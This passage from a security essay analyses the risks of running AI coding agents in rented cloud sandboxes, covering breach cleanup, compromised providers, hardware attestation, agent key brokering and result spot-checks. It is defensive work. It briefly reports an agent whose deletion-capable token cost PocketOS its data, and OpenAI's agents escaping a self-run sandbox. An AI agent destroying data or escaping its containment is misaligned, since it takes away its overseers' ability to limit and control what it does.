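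A deletion limit suited to routine cleanup may be much too low during an attack. Crabbox's program for checking old AWS records deletes nothing unless an operator turns deletion on. Even then, it deletes at most one machine per run, and by default it runs no more than once every two minutes. At that rate, removing 600 sandboxes would take about 20 hours.

The firm could instead delete ten of the isolated sandboxes, wait two minutes to see whether anyone's work fails, then delete the other 590 at 60 a minute. This would take about 12 minutes in total. If a deletion failed, the program should continue with the rest and leave that sandbox for a person to inspect, so that one protected sandbox couldn't stop the cleanup.

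The approval should also expire, perhaps an hour after the second person signs it. Any sandbox that appears later isn't on the list and needs a new decision. With the queue paused and the stolen key revoked, a new sandbox could mean that the intruder has another key or that some automatic process is still running. The firm should find out which before deleting more.

The firm should create the cleanup key just before it needs it and revoke it afterwards, so that a key that can delete resources isn't left available. PocketOS lost data because an agent had a token that allowed deletion. Where the provider allows, the key should be able to list and delete sandboxes but not create them or read stored secrets. An E2B key can do everything in its project, so there the firm has to rely on the key's short lifetime and keep it off the orchestrator's host.

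Revoking keys can interfere with automated cleanup. For each Daytona sandbox, Crabbox stores a fingerprint of the account settings and API key used to create it. If the key changes, even within the same organisation, Crabbox stops automatic cleanup because it can no longer confirm that the account is the original one. Crabbox's guidance is to finish deleting known sandboxes before replacing the key. That order works for routine maintenance, but during an attack it would give the thief more time, so the firm should revoke the key first, even though it may then have to delete some sandboxes by hand.

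A deletion deadline enforced by the provider avoids much of this work. When Crabbox creates a Daytona sandbox, it asks Daytona to delete the sandbox at a fixed time, which Daytona should do even if the coordinator has stopped working or lost its key. This removes the firm's forgotten sandboxes but not necessarily the intruder's, since someone with the provider key can create sandboxes without a deadline.

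## What protection is left if the provider itself is compromised?

Most of the cleanup described above assumes an honest provider. The firm revokes a key by asking the provider to refuse it, and concludes that a sandbox is gone when the provider's API stops listing it. An attacker who controls the provider's control plane can accept the revocation and deletion requests, report success, and leave the key working and the sandbox running.

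Scopes and quotas limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key, but the provider enforces them, so an attacker who controls the provider's systems can ignore them. That attacker doesn't need the firm's key, and can falsify the audit log because the provider writes it. Splitting the work into 20 projects no longer helps, because the same provider runs all 20. Unless the hardware prevents it, the attacker can also read a sandbox's memory from the host machine.

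### What the customer still controls

The firm can stop its orchestrator from sending new jobs. It can also disable downstream credentials at the code host or model company without relying on the sandbox provider. If each repository token lasts 30 minutes, all stolen tokens will stop working within 30 minutes of the firm issuing the last one.

A credential broker in a separate account also keeps working, but it may no longer be able to tell the firm's requests from an attacker's. If the provider issues the tokens that identify each sandbox, as Vercel does, an attacker who controls the provider could presumably issue a token for any of the firm's 400 real sandboxes. The broker would then add secrets to the attacker's requests. Its rules on paths and spending would still apply, though, and the firm could switch it off without the provider's help.

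| Measure | Against a stolen provider key | Against a compromised provider |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes, quotas and separate projects | Limit the thief | No protection |
| Revoking the provider key | Stops new requests with it | The attacker doesn't need it |
| Provider's logs and deletion reports | Usually reliable | Possibly false |
| Secrets never sent to the provider | Safe | Safe |
| Broker in a separate account | The thief can use secrets but not copy them | The same, until the firm switches it off |
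| Short-lived downstream credentials | Expire on time | Expire on time |
| Ownership records kept elsewhere | Reveal extra sandboxes | Show only what the firm requested |

### The nearest known cases

News coverage up to December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed breach of an AI sandbox provider's control plane. A provider might have failed to notice a breach, or disclosed it only on its own incident page. Intruders did get into several other cloud services in 2026.

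In April, an attacker broke into Context.ai, an outside AI tool, and used it to take over a Vercel employee's account. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then moved through its internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables that weren't marked as sensitive. The bulletin doesn't mention Vercel's sandboxes. It warns customers that deleting their projects or accounts isn't enough, because the stolen secrets may still give access to other systems.

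An intruder got into Rackspace Spot, a general cloud service that auctioned server capacity, on 17 November. According to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026), the intruder used stolen login credentials to create pods in customers' clusters and could read any secret there. Rackspace learned of the breach from a customer a day later. It then decided to close the service and gave customers until 8 December to leave, so they had to move their work as well as replace their secrets.

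The breach at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open models for other companies, is probably the most instructive example. In October, intruders used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables that customers had stored for evaluation jobs, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Fireworks advises customers in a guide to keep such credentials in its secret store and never in their code. This helps prevent accidental leaks, but it doesn't help when an intruder can read the store. Fireworks at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, then found that intruders had reached some of both, so a customer who waited for the final account would have replaced its secrets too late.

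Uber's security team oversaw the cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks to use. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that no alert went off because the attackers used Fireworks' valid credentials and its usual data flows. Uber eventually notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. Monitoring outside the provider therefore has to allow for an attacker using the provider's own access.

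The damage also spread beyond Fireworks' customers. Inc. Russia reports that the attack on the code editor Cursor began with an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks. The attacker then used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious extension.

### How a sandbox can prove what it runs

With the right hardware, a customer can trust the chip maker instead of the provider. A trusted execution environment is part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the hypervisor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP among the main examples. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, and the chip can sign reports that the cloud operator can't forge. Checking such a report from a distance is called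 remote attestation.

The report contains measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software that started. Changing one measured file changes the fingerprint. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose measurements cover the virtual machine's image, the container images, the startup commands and the mounted folders. If the commands were not measured, an attacker could start approved software with unsafe settings.

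Suppose the firm wants to give a sandbox a repository token without trusting the provider. A typical exchange would go like this:

1. The firm builds its image on its own machines and records the expected measurements.
2. The provider starts the image in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware measures it.
3. The firm's key service, which runs elsewhere, sends the sandbox a random number that it will use only once.
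4. The sandbox creates a key pair in protected memory. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the random number and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares every measurement. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the token with the public key, so that only this sandbox can read it.

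If the provider starts an altered image, step 5 fails and the token never leaves the key service. The provider can still refuse to run the sandbox or shut it down during a job.

A correct measurement also doesn't make the software safe. It covers only the software loaded at startup, so it won't reveal a hostile package that the agent installs an hour later. Providers also put programs in sandboxes to carry out remote commands. If the firm's approved image includes one that accepts commands from the provider's API, an attacker in the control plane can use it to get the token, and every measurement will still match. The firm would need a version that accepts commands only from its own orchestrator.

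### The Agent Authenticator's compromised image

The Agent Authenticator, Ganesan's proposal for giving agents hardware-held keys, covers the case where an attacker controls a cloud sandbox's software image but not the confidential-computing hardware underneath. The key service releases an agent's keys only to an environment whose measurements match the expected values, so the altered image gets none.

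The design also limits what an approved agent can do. Each key works for one service and lasts for one task. The agent never holds the key. Instead, a separate program, the authenticator, checks the agent's requests against limits a person has approved before signing them on its behalf.

The authenticator also keeps a signed record of every action, and each record includes a fingerprint of the one before. It passes the latest fingerprint to each service it contacts, so GitHub, for example, would hold evidence if anyone later rewrote the records. This would help a customer who can no longer trust the provider's logs.

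Ganesan's evaluation is a written argument, since there is no full implementation to test. Ganesan argues that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. None of the five involved a compromised cloud image or sandbox provider, so they offer no evidence about this adversary.

Ganesan's threat model excludes a compromised identity provider, an attacker with administrator rights on a developer's machine, and a person who knowingly approves harmful actions. It also excludes physical attacks on secure hardware, which matters most here because a provider, or the company that houses its servers, can physically reach the machines. *Double Blind Evals* argues that someone inspecting the memory would find only encrypted data, but accepts that leaked chip secrets or mishandled certification keys would break the scheme. Trusting Intel or AMD as well as the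 provider's hardware security is still better than trusting the control plane alone.

The design uses methods that many services already support, such as OAuth and SSH, so those services don't have to adopt a new protocol. If a service supports none of these methods, the authenticator may obtain an ordinary token through a broker, but it gives the action a low assurance rating.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) goes further in treating the cloud provider as an attacker. Its system, Omega, lets users check that they are securely connected to a genuine Omega instance, and later that a result came from one. The paper checks these properties in formal models, including cases where a compromised agent leaks all its secrets. However, it models attestation and agent execution separately, which leaves more room for error in how the two interact.

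Attestation can also protect results on their way back. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a measured program runs the agent and obtains a signed report for each response. The report includes:

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

Here *x* is the user's input and *r* is the response. Changing either one changes *d*, so the report no longer matches. If the firm's test program did the same, an attacker at the provider couldn't change a failure to a pass after the test finished. The code under test might still fool the test program from inside.

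*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this field, calls confidential computing a useful but partial defence. Most of the stronger evidence is about running models, and much less is about agents' memory and actions. The survey also finds that many systems protect only selected parts. The firm could likewise protect only its test program and the few jobs that need valuable secrets, which would be less work than converting all 400 sandboxes.

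### Self-hosting moves the duties too

A customer can avoid the sandbox provider by running the sandboxes itself, but then it has to do the provider's work. Under Anthropic's division of responsibility, Anthropic protects the agent sessions and the work queue, and isolates its customers from one another. The customer has to harden the sandbox image, restrict outbound traffic, protect the environment key and isolate different users' untrusted code. If the program that runs the agent's tools crashes before it cleans up, the customer also has to find and delete the copy of the agent's memory left on the disk.

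Anthropic doesn't inspect the customer's image and can't detect a compromised package in it. It also doesn't isolate tools from one another inside the sandbox.

In Anthropic's documentation, "self-hosted" sandboxes can run on a provider's machines as well as the customer's own. A firm that rents sandboxes from Daytona for Anthropic's agents has the same duties as one that uses its own machines, but it still depends on Daytona's control plane.

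A customer that runs its own sandbox software on rented servers still depends on the server company. Fireworks had a second breach on 24 October, the day after a security problem at the outside cloud company that hosted its research machines. Intruders used that access to run their own programs on Fireworks' development systems and reach more customer data. A self-hosting customer also still relies on the agent service. An attacker who controlled Anthropic's work queue could presumably send commands to the customer's sandboxes wherever they ran.

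A customer that hosts its own sandboxes may not isolate them better than a provider would. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI ran itself, while Modal's isolation apparently held. At the example's prices, the invented firm spends about $350,000 a year on sandboxes. That budget would have to cover servers and staff who could fix a kernel flaw at short notice, and I doubt it would buy better isolation than a good provider offers. Self-hosting makes more sense for a company that already runs its own secure infrastructure.

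### Repeating a sample of jobs elsewhere

The firm can look for false results by repeating some jobs at another company or on its own machines. If a share *f* of the results is false, a randomly chosen job has a 1 − *f* chance of being genuine. The chance that *n* repeated jobs include at least one false result is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 1% false results and 100 repeats, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

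| Share of false results | 100 repeats | 300 repeats | 3,000 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

The firm runs 19,200 jobs a day, so tampering with 1% of them would produce 192 false results. An attacker who altered only five would have a better than 92% chance of escaping detection if the firm repeated 300 jobs. Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread tampering but would probably miss a few carefully chosen changes.

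The formula assumes that the firm picks each job to repeat independently and at random. The firm should choose after the results have come back, using a program outside the provider account. Otherwise, the attacker could find out which jobs will be repeated and leave them alone. The firm shouldn't repeat 100 consecutive jobs, because the attacker may have altered work from a different hour.

The jobs also have to be repeatable. An agent may write different code each time, so the firm should keep the returned patch, apply it to a clean copy of the repository and repeat only the tests. Some tests still fail at random. If 1% of untampered tests give a different result the second time, 300 repeats will produce about three false alarms, so the firm should rerun any test whose result changed before accusing anyone.

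Both runs need the same software versions. Singh and colleagues warn that evidence decays when nobody records the versions or keeps scripts for replaying a test. But the firm should build the second environment from its own instructions, because copying the provider's image could reproduce the same false result.

Repeating the tests won't reveal stolen code or a malicious line in a patch that still passes. It also means giving another company a copy of the code, unless the firm uses its own machines. But even if each repeat takes half an hour, 300 repeats a day cost only $15, compared with a daily sandbox bill of $960. If one of the original results turns out to be false, repeating the whole day's tests costs another $960, with no model charges because the agent doesn't have to run again.
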